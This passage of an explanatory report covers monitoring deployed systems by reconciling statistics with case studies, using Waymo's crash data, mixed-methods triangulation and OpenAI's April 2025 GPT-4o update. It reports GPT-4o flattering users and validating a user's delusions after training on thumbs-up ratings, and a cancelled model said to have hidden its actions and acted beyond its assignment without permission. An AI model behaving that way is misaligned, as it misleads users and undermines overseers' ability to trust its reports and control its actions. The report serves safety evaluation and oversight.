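| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The reductions nearly match, but the human crash rates behind them differ by a factor of 2.5. For San Francisco they differ by a factor of five, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' analysis. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while the other analysis uses the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both analyses clearly favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage depends on the benchmark. In San Francisco, the reduction is 90% by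 one method and 76% by the other.

The two analyses also aren't fully independent. Both use the same federal reports and Waymo's own mileage figures, so an error in the mileage would affect both. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist of methods for such studies.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82% in Waymo's data, and the company says its airbags work whether or not anyone is on board. Teoh and colleagues also caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a system "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

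Figures for smaller groups can be very uncertain. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate slightly above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles and is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate there was 84% below its benchmark.

Reading every narrative will become impractical as fleets grow. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) quotes Teoh as saying that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The study recommends compulsory mileage reports by month and location. These would make it easier to compare cities, but they wouldn't show how often a car met a particular hazard.

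### School buses and closed freeways

In 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing to let children on or off. Austin's school district counted 19 such cases in the first months of the school year. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo issued a recall in December in the form of a software update. The district said that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had reported updating the software. It asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until the company had solved the problem.

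Waymo's cars had a separate problem on freeways. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, and by June 2026 its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had passed ramp closure signs. Waymo paused freeway service and recalled almost its whole fleet. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures.

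Freeway rides later resumed. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

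Waymo responded that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the California order didn't cover. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that a further recall in November cited 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and that Waymo had no final fix.

The 82% reduction could not have revealed either problem, because the comparison leaves out freeways and passing a school bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. The narratives in federal crash reports wouldn't have helped much either, because most of these failures would never have led to a report. The evidence came from people who saw the cars, such as other drivers, and from officials responsible for the buses and roads.

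### How a safer system can be worse in one setting

Even if a company counts every failure, an average can hide a dangerous setting. Suppose a driverless system and human drivers each make a million trips, including 1,000 through a rare setting such as a closed lane. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Trips | System's failures | Human drivers' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare setting | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 5 (0.5%) |
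| Everything else | 999,000 | 20 (0.002%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| All trips | 1,000,000 | 70 | 105 |

Overall, the system fails a third less often than human drivers, but in the rare setting it fails ten times as often as they do. That setting makes up only 0.1% of trips but produces 50 of the system's 70 failures. The bottom row shows that the system is safer on the average trip, but a road worker behind the cones would need the top row to see the higher risk there.

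The overall result also depends on how often the rare setting comes up. If the company expands its service and 2,000 trips in a million meet closed lanes, the system will fail about 120 times and human drivers about 110. The system's advantage disappears even though it drives as well as before in both settings. An average from one city or type of road may therefore not hold for another. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, as saying that meaningful assessment "must be context-specific".

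The table treats all failures as equally serious. The system could fail less often but do more harm overall if failures in the rare setting are more likely to kill someone, for example because they happen at freeway speed near people on foot.

### From a case to a rate

A company can't break its data down by every possible setting in advance because there are too many, but it can use a case to choose which setting to check. For example, after the case of the three cars on Highway 101, it could check freeway lanes closed for construction. The team should define the setting by what was on the road, such as cones, signs or barriers, and not by what the software perceived. It also has to decide how broad the setting is. Including all roadworks would add many easy encounters and lower the failure rate, while limiting the setting to closures on Highway 101 at a certain hour might leave only a handful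 of encounters.

The earlier cases suggest an even broader setting, since a stopped school bus, a construction closure and a line of patrol cars all temporarily override the usual rules of the road. The three failures may have separate causes. But if Waymo's cars have trouble with such changes in general, fixing their response to cones won't be enough, and the company should also check how they respond to hand signals and accident scenes.

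Next, the team measures exposure by counting encounters with closed lanes rather than total miles, because a car can drive for weeks without meeting one. The car's own logs may omit some of these encounters, since the software may not record a closure it doesn't recognise. In the illustrative example, suppose the system recognises 950 of the 1,000 closures and handles them without failure, but fails at all 50 of the others. A search of the logs for recognised closures would find 950 encounters and no failures.

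The team therefore needs a list of encounters that doesn't depend on the software. For freeways, it could match the cars' locations with the highway authority's record of closures. For school buses, it could use the buses' location data and cameras. The list should include encounters where nothing went wrong.

The failure rate in a setting is the number of failures divided by the number of encounters. With 50 failures in 1,000 encounters, the rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. One failure in 20 encounters also gives a rate of 5%, but the interval is 0.1% to 25%. If the team searches hundreds of settings for bad results, a few will look dangerous by chance, so it should estimate the rate from encounters other than those that drew its attention to the setting.

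A fair comparison also needs the human rate in the same setting, which may not have been measured. Police record crashes, but probably nobody records every driver who enters a closed lane and leaves it safely. Observers or roadside cameras could provide an estimate. Otherwise, the company and the regulator have to agree on an acceptable rate without one.

#### Checking the fix

After an update, the team has to count again, because similar failures occurred after Waymo tried to correct the school-bus and freeway problems. The recall counts don't include how many closures the cars met, so they don't show whether the June fix for freeways helped. Suppose, using invented numbers of closures, that the cars had met 2,000 before the fix and 10,000 since, and that all 11 entries in the November recall happened after it. The rate would have fallen from 0.65% to 0.11%. If the cars had met only 1,000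 closures since the fix, the rate would have risen to 1.1%.

In the illustrative example, the system fails in 5% of encounters before the fix. If it then handles 100 encounters without a failure, the fix has almost certainly helped, because an unchanged system would have only a 0.6% chance of doing so. But by the rule of three, the fixed system's failure rate could still be as high as 3%, six times the human rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human 0.5% would take about 600 encounters without a failure, or about 600,000 trips at one encounter per 1,000 trips.

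The company can collect encounters faster by sending cars to known closures or building artificial ones. But cars may do better on a test course than on a real freeway, so the team should report the two kinds of encounter separately.

### Acting on a few cases

Some people object that acting on individual failures could take a safer system off the road. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, warning against "overreactions caused by a single viral video". Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, the Cruise case and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In the illustrative example, replacing the system with human drivers everywhere would raise the number of failures from 70 to 105.

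But a regulator can restrict the system in one setting without withdrawing it entirely. If human drivers took over only the 1,000 trips in the rare setting, there would be 5 failures there and 20 elsewhere, for a total of 25, which is fewer than if the system were used everywhere or nowhere. California took a similar approach when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets.

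The freeway ban is much broader than the problem, because most freeway trips never encounter a construction closure. A narrower rule might not work, because a car can't avoid a closure that its software doesn't recognise. A restriction has to be based on something the company can identify reliably, such as a type of road, a time of day or a published list of closures. The Austin school district's request named places and times. Sierra Daily News describes new California rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of.

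Restrictions can cause harm that the total of 25 leaves out. Passengers may travel with a worse-than-average human driver, or the driverless car may take a longer route on city streets. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on those streets, so enough extra driving would injure people. A regulator should compare that harm with the harm it expects the restriction to prevent on freeways. The lack of injuries in the Highway 101 incident is weak evidence that the danger on freeways is small, because one car hitting a road crew could kill several people.

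A regulator can sometimes act before it has millions of miles of data. Suppose it would accept a failure rate of 0.5% in closed lanes, and the system fails in three of its first 50 encounters (these numbers are also invented). A system that met the standard would have only about a 0.2% chance of failing three or more times. But if all three failures happened at the same closure, they might have a single cause, such as one badly placed sign. If the regulator counted them as one event, they would be weak evidence that the system missed the standard, because a system that met it would have about a 22% chance of at least one failure in 50 encounters. Three cars making the same mistake would still show that the fault wasn't limited to one vehicle and that other cars with the same software might repeat it.

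The restriction should also come with a test for lifting it. Paoletto reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before resuming freeway service. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Those tests could supply the encounters it needs, provided it counts as a failure every entry the specialist has to prevent.

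## What to conclude when cases and statistics disagree

Waymo's low crash rate and the reports of its cars entering closed freeway lanes are both accurate despite seeming to conflict, because they concern different situations. In other conflicts, one source is wrong. A monitoring team can't tell which kind of conflict it has unless someone compares the analysts' statistics with the investigators' cases. Health researchers have the same problem when they combine a trial or survey with interviews. *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain, Murphy and Nicholl, 2010) describes ways to make the comparison.

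### Putting the findings in one table

Farmer and colleagues developed the triangulation protocol in 2006. It begins after researchers have analysed each source separately. They write every finding as a short statement, such as "users prefer the new version", and put the statements in one table, with a row for each finding and a column for each source. They then compare the sources within each row and choose one of four marks:

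- agreement, if the sources support the same conclusion
- partial agreement, if they add different but compatible information
- contradiction, which the researchers call "dissonance"
- silence, if one source has evidence on the point and another has none

Usage data often lack something a case study found for a harmless reason, such as when an investigator learns it from a user's family and chat logs don't record it. The gap is worth investigating when we would expect the data to show the finding. If several lawsuits concern conversations about self-harm in Spanish, and the self-harm classifier has never flagged a conversation in Spanish, the classifier probably doesn't work in that language.

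Farmer and colleagues require two researchers to make the comparison together. In a monitoring team, these could be the analyst who produced the statistics and the investigator who read the cases, since each knows how their own evidence can be wrong.

Cases can change a conclusion even when they partly agree with the statistics. O'Cathain and colleagues describe a study of a new emergency service for opening blocked heart arteries. In a survey, carers of patients in the new service were more likely than other carers to say that visiting the hospital was inconvenient. Interviews supported this finding, but carers gave the inconvenience little weight because the service was saving a relative's life. With the survey alone, the researchers might have treated the inconvenience as a serious fault.

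### Following a thread and comparing case by case

The protocol compares finished results. "Following a thread", a technique from Moran-Ellis and colleagues, starts earlier, during the analysis. Researchers take a question or theme from one source and pursue it through the others.

O'Cathain and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Adamson and colleagues of why people go to the doctor. In 22 interviews, people talked about rationing their own visits to avoid wasting scarce care. The researchers therefore expected that, among 911 survey respondents, those who thought people misused health services would be less willing to seek help, but they were just as willing. The researchers went back to the interviews and noticed that people thought other patients wasted doctors' time, but not that they did so themselves. Interviewees also considered anxiety a good reason to go, and when the researchers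 tested this in the survey, anxiety about symptoms did predict whether people would seek help.

A mixed-methods matrix is useful when researchers have both kinds of data on the same cases. Each row is one case, and the columns hold all the data on it. O'Cathain and colleagues built one for 21 health studies, using measures of what each study had published and an interview with one of its researchers. Interviewees believed that a team needed an experienced qualitative researcher to get its qualitative work published, but two rows showed that such experience was neither necessary nor sufficient.

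For a chatbot, each row of the matrix could be a conversation, with columns for the classifier's score, the user's rating and an investigator's judgement after reading it. Separate averages might show only that users are happy and that investigators have found some bad replies. The matrix would show whether users were happy with those replies.

### A trial with four sets of data

*Discrepancies between qualitative and quantitative evaluation of randomised controlled trial results* (Tonkin-Crine, Anthierens and colleagues, 2016) applied the protocol to a trial of two ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing for coughs. The trial covered 246 general practices in six countries. Some doctors received communication training and a booklet to give to patients. Others received a device that tests for C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation that can help a doctor decide whether a patient needs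 antibiotics. A third group received both, and a control group received neither. Both methods reduced prescribing.

The researchers had data from interviews with 62 patients and 66 doctors, and from questionnaires completed by 2,886 patients and 346 doctors. They listed 74 findings and merged duplicates to get 39. Three analysts marked these independently, agreed on 33 and settled the other six by discussion. These four data sets can be paired in six ways, so the 39 findings gave 234 comparisons. In 58 of these, neither data set had any evidence on the finding, and in 123 only one did. In the remaining 53, the data sets agreed in 18, partly agreed in 32 and contradicted each other in three.

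More than three quarters of the comparisons could therefore neither confirm nor contradict anything. Tonkin-Crine and colleagues say this was partly because different researchers wrote the questionnaires and interview guides separately. A monitoring team can avoid some of these gaps if, before collecting data, it chooses a few questions that both its statistics and its case studies will address.

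One contradiction was between doctors and patients. Doctors said a test result helped convince patients who expected antibiotics that they didn't need any. Patients saw the test as a tool for the doctor, and many said they trusted the doctor's decision with or without it. The researchers concluded that doctors overestimated how much persuasion patients needed. The patients were the better source here because the doctors were guessing what patients thought.

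The other two contradictions concerned satisfaction. In the questionnaires, patients who had taken the test were less satisfied than others, as were patients whose doctors had received only the test. In the interviews, hardly anyone was dissatisfied. The researchers found that, among patients who could have had the test, 87% of those interviewed had received it, compared with 38% overall. Patients with good experiences may also have been more willing to be interviewed. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the questionnaires.

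The difference in testing can't explain the conflict by itself. More of the interviewees had been tested, so if tested patients were less satisfied, the interviewees should have been less satisfied too, but they were more satisfied. A better explanation is that happy patients were more willing to volunteer. The researchers also couldn't tell whether patients disliked the test or just preferred the booklet. Linking each patient's interview to their questionnaire might have helped, but the researchers didn't have time to do this for so many people.

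### The order in which to test explanations

When a case and a statistic conflict, the team should check for five explanations in this order: different populations, different definitions, different periods, measurement error, and a real difference between groups. The team can usually check the first three in a few hours using documents and dates. Measurement error takes longer because people have to read records. A real difference between groups comes last because an analyst who divides the data in enough ways will always find some group that seems to explain the conflict.

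For example, a company's dashboard might show that sycophantic conversations, in which a chatbot flatters users or agrees with them too readily, fell from 2% to 1% after an update. Over the same period, complaints about sycophancy doubled from 100 to 200. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

The team first checks whether the complaints and the dashboard cover the same people. The dashboard may include only the company's own app, while some complaints come from users of other companies' products built on the same model. The team then compares definitions. The classifier may count only flattery, while users are complaining that the chatbot confirmed a relative's delusions. In the study of public ChatGPT conversations, a broader definition of mental-health discussion raised its measured prevalence 23-fold.

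The team should next check when the conversations behind the complaints took place. If 60 of the 200 later complaints concern conversations from before the update, the correct totals are 160 before and 140 after, so complaints fell slightly instead of doubling. The team should also allow for more complaints about the later period, since these may take months to arrive.

People check for measurement error by reading random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations from before and after the update. Flattery may have become subtler, so that the classifier misses more of it. If the classifier's recall fell from 80% to 40%, the dashboard would show a fall from 2% to 1% even if the true rate of flattery stayed at 2.5%.

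Finally, the overall rate may have fallen while one group's rate rose. If 5% of conversations are about relationships, and sycophancy rises from 6% to 9% in those but falls from 1.8% to 0.6% in the rest, the overall rate still falls by about half, from 2% to 1%. Sycophancy rates can differ widely between topics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, found sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

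Several explanations can be true at once, so the team should recalculate the size of the disagreement after each step and continue if any remains.

### When agreement proves little

Agreement between cases and statistics also needs checking, because both can contain the same mistake. For example, the main calculation of chatbot harm used OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The incident database that seemed to support this calculation included the same estimate, which it had picked up from news coverage.

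Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether two measures err independently. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that an update made a chatbot safer. Each of its two measures shows an improvement 80% of the time if the chatbot is safer and 30% of the time if it isn't. After one measure shows an improvement, the probability that the chatbot is safer rises to 73%. After both do, it rises to 88% if the measures err independently, but stays at 73% if the second always makes the same mistakes as the first.

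To find shared mistakes, the team can trace each figure back to the records, the definition and the classifier behind it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it had to decide whether to trust good statistics or a vague sense of unease. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what the company knew before the launch and why it went ahead.

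OpenAI checked updates in several ways. Offline evaluations used prepared tests to score a model's personality and its abilities in areas such as maths and coding. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged its behaviour. Safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used it.

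The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking "your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

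Applied to what OpenAI says it knew before the launch, the protocol gives this table:

| Finding or question | Offline tests | A/B test | Expert testers | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like the new version | No data | Yes | No data | Silence |
| The model behaves well | Generally yes | Users seemed content | "Felt" slightly off | Contradiction |
| The change in tone and style is a concern | No specific result reported | No direct measure | Yes, for some | Silence |
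| The model agrees with users too readily | No specific test | No suitable measure | Not explicitly raised | No evidence from any source |

The last row mattered most, but a team following the protocol strictly would have omitted it, because the rows come from findings and nobody had a finding about sycophancy. OpenAI had reasons to add it, because its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. A team can prevent such omissions by writing a row for each known risk before looking at any results.

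The contradiction in the second row should have led OpenAI to investigate further. The testers could have pointed to the replies that seemed wrong, and other staff could have looked for similar ones in the A/B test. A table of those conversations might have revealed replies that users rated highly but careful readers found worrying.

#### What the testers may have known

Press accounts suggest that the warnings were stronger. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The newspaper describes the model as too eager to validate users and keep them talking. If the team had identified that fault, the last row of the table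 would contain a warning.

Signs had also appeared before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March the company's leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both have. If the current version was already too agreeable, the test could at best have shown that the update made it worse.

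The dates also limit how much of the harm the April update can explain. The Decoder reports that the newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Adam Raine, one of those who died, had been using ChatGPT more and more for several months before the update. The update was fully available for only a few days, so the cases are better evidence of a longer-running problem than of a single bad update.

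#### The diagnosis

OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new training signal that rewarded replies likely to earn a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Lambert argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that when training uses several rewards, a model improves most on whichever is easiest to raise.

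The measures in the A/B test included the same thumbs-up ratings. Because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn those ratings, the good result was weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with flattery that people come to regret. It would probably help less with false beliefs, since Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still tended to rate the conversations well.

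### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It also promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Outsiders had little way to check at first whether it kept these promises. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

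OpenAI's later figures suggest that its models improved. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu, reports that sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The two results agree, but both come from OpenAI. If they use the same definition of sycophancy, both could miss the subtler kind that experts cited by Georgetown Law worry about. They also don't show how OpenAI decides whether to launch a model.

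A launch cancelled in September 2026 is better evidence on that point. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model had failed to meet its safety standards in internal testing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during tasks and acted beyond its assignment without asking permission.

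In May 2025, OpenAI said it used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. The cancellation suggests it now blocks launches over this kind of behaviour, as it promised. But Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions. OpenAI therefore had poor test results to justify the decision. The harder part of the promise is to stop a launch when the numbers look good and only the testers are worried. There seems to be no public example of that, though a company might never announce such a decision, especially about a minor update.

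### How often is unease wrong?

The GPT-4o episode gives companies a reason to trust their testers, but one episode can't show how often anecdotes are right when they disagree with data. Lambert quotes a remark by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that in such cases "the anecdotes are usually right", but there are examples on both sides. In the antibiotics trial, the questionnaires were more reliable than the interviews, and many sincere stories about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin turned out to be wrong.

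The episode is famous because the launch went badly. Testers may have felt equally uneasy about many updates that caused no trouble, and nobody has published how often this happens. Lambert writes that strange models are common and that people testing one can convince themselves it is good or bad. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release. With that many, a few are likely to look wrong by chance.

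To find out how well testers' unease predicts harm, a company would need to record it before every launch. Each tester would write down a level of concern, with examples, before seeing the A/B results or hearing what colleagues thought. The company would later record whether the update caused serious harm. It could then calculate how often testers had worried about updates that caused serious harm and how often they had worried about those that didn't.

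This would take a long time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If, hypothetically, 5% of such updates caused serious harm, the company would see one harmful update every four years on average at that pace. Companies could learn faster by pooling their records or by also counting milder faults. They would also have to account for blocked launches, whose effects on users nobody can observe. Keeping the blocked versions and retesting them once better evaluations exist would partly solve this problem.

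### Deciding without that record

Until companies have such records, they can at least make their assumptions explicit. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers.

Before any testing, a company thinks there is a 5% chance that an update will cause serious harm, which is odds of 1 to 19. The A/B test then goes well. Users often like a harmful update too, so this result is 0.9 times as likely for a harmful update as for a harmless one. This number is called a likelihood ratio. Testers also feel uneasy, which is four times as likely if the update is harmful. If the two pieces of evidence err independently, the company can multiply the odds by both ratios:

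odds of serious harm = 1/19 × 0.9 × 4 ≈ 0.19

probability of serious harm = 0.19 / (1 + 0.19) ≈ 16%

The update is still probably harmless, but whether to delay it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that launching a harmful update is ten times as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one. If p is the probability that the update is harmful, launching has an expected loss of 10p and delaying has an expected loss of 1 − p. Delaying is better when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 16%, the expected loss is about 1.6 for launching and 0.84 for delaying, so the company should delay.

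If the company followed this rule every time, about five out of six delays would turn out to be unnecessary. Staff might then conclude that the testers were overcautious and start to ignore them, even though the rule was saving the company money and protecting its users from harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as this table shows. Each row changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

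| Assumption changed | Probability of harm | Delay if above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 9% | Delay |
| Unease is only twice as likely if harm is present | 8.7% | 9% | Launch, narrowly |
| The initial probability of harm is 2% | 6.8% | 9% | Launch |
| The A/B test is more informative (ratio of 0.3) | 5.9% | 9% | Launch |
| A harmful launch costs only five times a needless delay | 16% | 17% | Launch, narrowly |

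The ratio of 4 is the one number here that nobody has measured, and the decision changes if the true ratio is below about 2.1. A second worried tester would raise the probability from 16% to 43% if the two had reached their judgements independently and each judgement had a ratio of 4. If one tester was worried only because they had heard the other's opinion, the probability would hardly change.

A harmful launch also does less damage if the company can notice the harm and reverse the update quickly. OpenAI took a few days, which limited the damage. But harm that develops over months could affect many people before anyone considers a rollback.

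OpenAI describes a choice between withholding the update and launching it, but it could also have investigated the testers' concerns first. Suppose that staff could read several hundred conversations from the A/B test, at a tenth of the loss from a needless delay, and that this check would catch 80% of harmful updates and raise a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. A bad result would raise the probability of harm from 16% to about 60%, so the company would delay, while a good result would lower it to about 4%, so the company would launch. The expected loss, including the check itself, would be about 0.5, compared with 0.84 for delaying without a check and 1.6 for launching without one.

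## Who does the work, with what access, and what must be reported

To check its testers' concerns against several hundred real conversations, a company needs someone with permission to read them. Its own records may still not be enough, because several organisations often hold parts of the evidence about a single failure.

### Who holds which evidence

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot tells a customer to take a dangerous dose. The table shows what each party would typically know.

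| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that went in and out, the model version, classifier flags | Who the customer was and what happened next |
| Pharmacy chain | The customer's account, the complaint, its own instructions to the model | Similar failures in other companies' products |
| Regulator | Reports that the law requires, and powers to ask for more | Ordinary use and most near misses |
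| Outside researchers | Public incidents and their own tests | Private conversations and exposure |
| Customer and family | What the customer took and how ill they became | Whether anyone else got the same answer |

Sidhu and colleagues add cloud providers and partner companies to the list, and conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly offered a channel for reporting problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to monitor or identify their models' output in other companies' products. Internal practice may be better than these policies suggest.

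### Where a case loses its records

To investigate the pharmacy complaint, someone has to find the conversation behind it. The complaint must include enough detail to identify the conversation, the pharmacy must be able to match it to a request it sent to the developer, and the developer must still have the record. Any of these conditions can fail. A customer who phones the pharmacy won't know a conversation number, and a relative may not know which account to ask about. If the developer deletes business customers' data after 30 days (an illustrative period), the record will be gone by the time a complaint arrives three months later.

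The cases a developer can match to conversations may give a false picture of where failures happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people complain about the same fault, 50 using the developer's own app and 50 using other companies' products. The developer finds the conversations behind 36 of the complaints about its app, but only 5 of the others. About 88% of the conversations it can study come from its own app, although half of the complaints concern products built by others.

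Most of the remedies are simple. The chatbot can show a reference number that users can copy into a complaint, and the pharmacy can store that number alongside the developer's request number. A complaint can automatically pause deletion of the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that logs record inputs, outputs, the model version and its settings, with a dated history of every change. Their proposed incident report form has fields for the model's name and version but not for a conversation identifier, so an investigator might be unable to find the record even with a fully completed form.

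Without an identifier, an investigator can search by medicine and approximate date. But if the search returns 40 conversations, at least 39 belong to other people who never agreed to let anyone read about their health.

### Privacy against investigation

Aggregated analysis avoids reading users' conversations, but it prevents investigators from tracing a result back to an individual case. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that employees have no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research or product analysis. A family who reads that 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality can't learn from that figure whether their relative's was one of them. Staff can trace results to individual conversations only in the version of Clio used for safety investigations.

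Removing names from conversations doesn't resolve the conflict. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. A person who writes to a chatbot for months about their job, illness and marriage may be recognisable without a name, and an editor who removes those details may also remove what explains the failure.

A company can let a few of its own staff read conversations under strict controls. This is fast and covers users who never complained. The main drawback is that the company investigates itself, so users have to trust both its discretion and its conclusions. A small team can also become a bottleneck. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering and a record of everyone who opens them, which would let an auditor check later who read what.

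Another option is to ask the person affected for consent. They can also supply what the logs lack, such as hospital records or an account of what they did next. But some of the people whose cases matter most have died or are too ill to decide, and a conversation may contain other people's private information. People who agree may also differ from those who refuse, as probably happened with the interviews in the antibiotics trial. Relying on consent makes it hard to find comparison cases, because people whose conversations went well have no reason to contact the company.

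A company could ask users in advance to volunteer their conversations for safety research. If 1% of users agreed and they were typical, investigators would have about 10 failures to study in the earlier example of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1,000 of 10 million conversations. That may be enough for case studies, but not for tracking the failure rate.

Independent investigators can challenge the company's interpretation, as METR may do in its investigation of Anthropic's security-test incidents. Their work takes time and requires secure access, and they may depend on the company to tell them which records exist. A company can instead analyze its own data to answer outsiders' questions, as Anthropic did for the Stanford and Oxford researchers. This protects users better, but the outsiders cannot check individual cases.

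Aggregated analysis, restricted access, consent and outside audits work better together. A company can use aggregated analysis by default and let authorised staff open individual conversations only for a written reason that a second person approves. It can ask for the user's consent whenever it can reach them without putting them at risk. An outside auditor can then check random samples of the conversations staff opened and of the access requests the company refused, since a company could use privacy as an excuse not to look.

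### Escalation rules

A team should decide what triggers action before a difficult case arrives, when nobody yet has a launch or a reputation to protect. Some single cases should trigger action whatever the rate:

- **A death or serious injury with a plausible link to the system.** The team preserves the records the same day and begins an investigation.
- **An agent that enters or changes a system without permission.** The team stops similar runs, tells the system's owner and searches for other cases.
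- **A failure that recurs after a fix.** The team treats the fix as unproven and counts again.

The team should investigate a plausible link but not automatically withdraw the product, because the link may be a coincidence. It should restrict the product immediately if the same harm could soon happen to someone else and the restriction would do less damage than waiting.

Rates should trigger case studies, but the threshold has to allow for chance. In an illustrative example, a team tracks 50 groups of conversations that each average four confirmed failures a week, with counts varying only by chance.

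| Rule for starting a case study | False alarms a year | Average time to notice a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in a week | 21 | 3.5 weeks |
| 13 failures in a week | Fewer than 1 | 16 weeks |
| 30 failures in four weeks | Fewer than 1 | 6 weeks |

The four-week rule is much faster than the stricter weekly rule and raises about as many false alarms, because random variation is proportionally smaller in a larger count. The team could also start a case study when a classifier and a second judge disagree about a group, or when complaints and the measured rate move in opposite directions. Sidhu and colleagues advise teams to write down how many false alarms and missed failures they will tolerate. They also warn that rules for reducing alerts must never hide severe cases or new kinds of anomaly.

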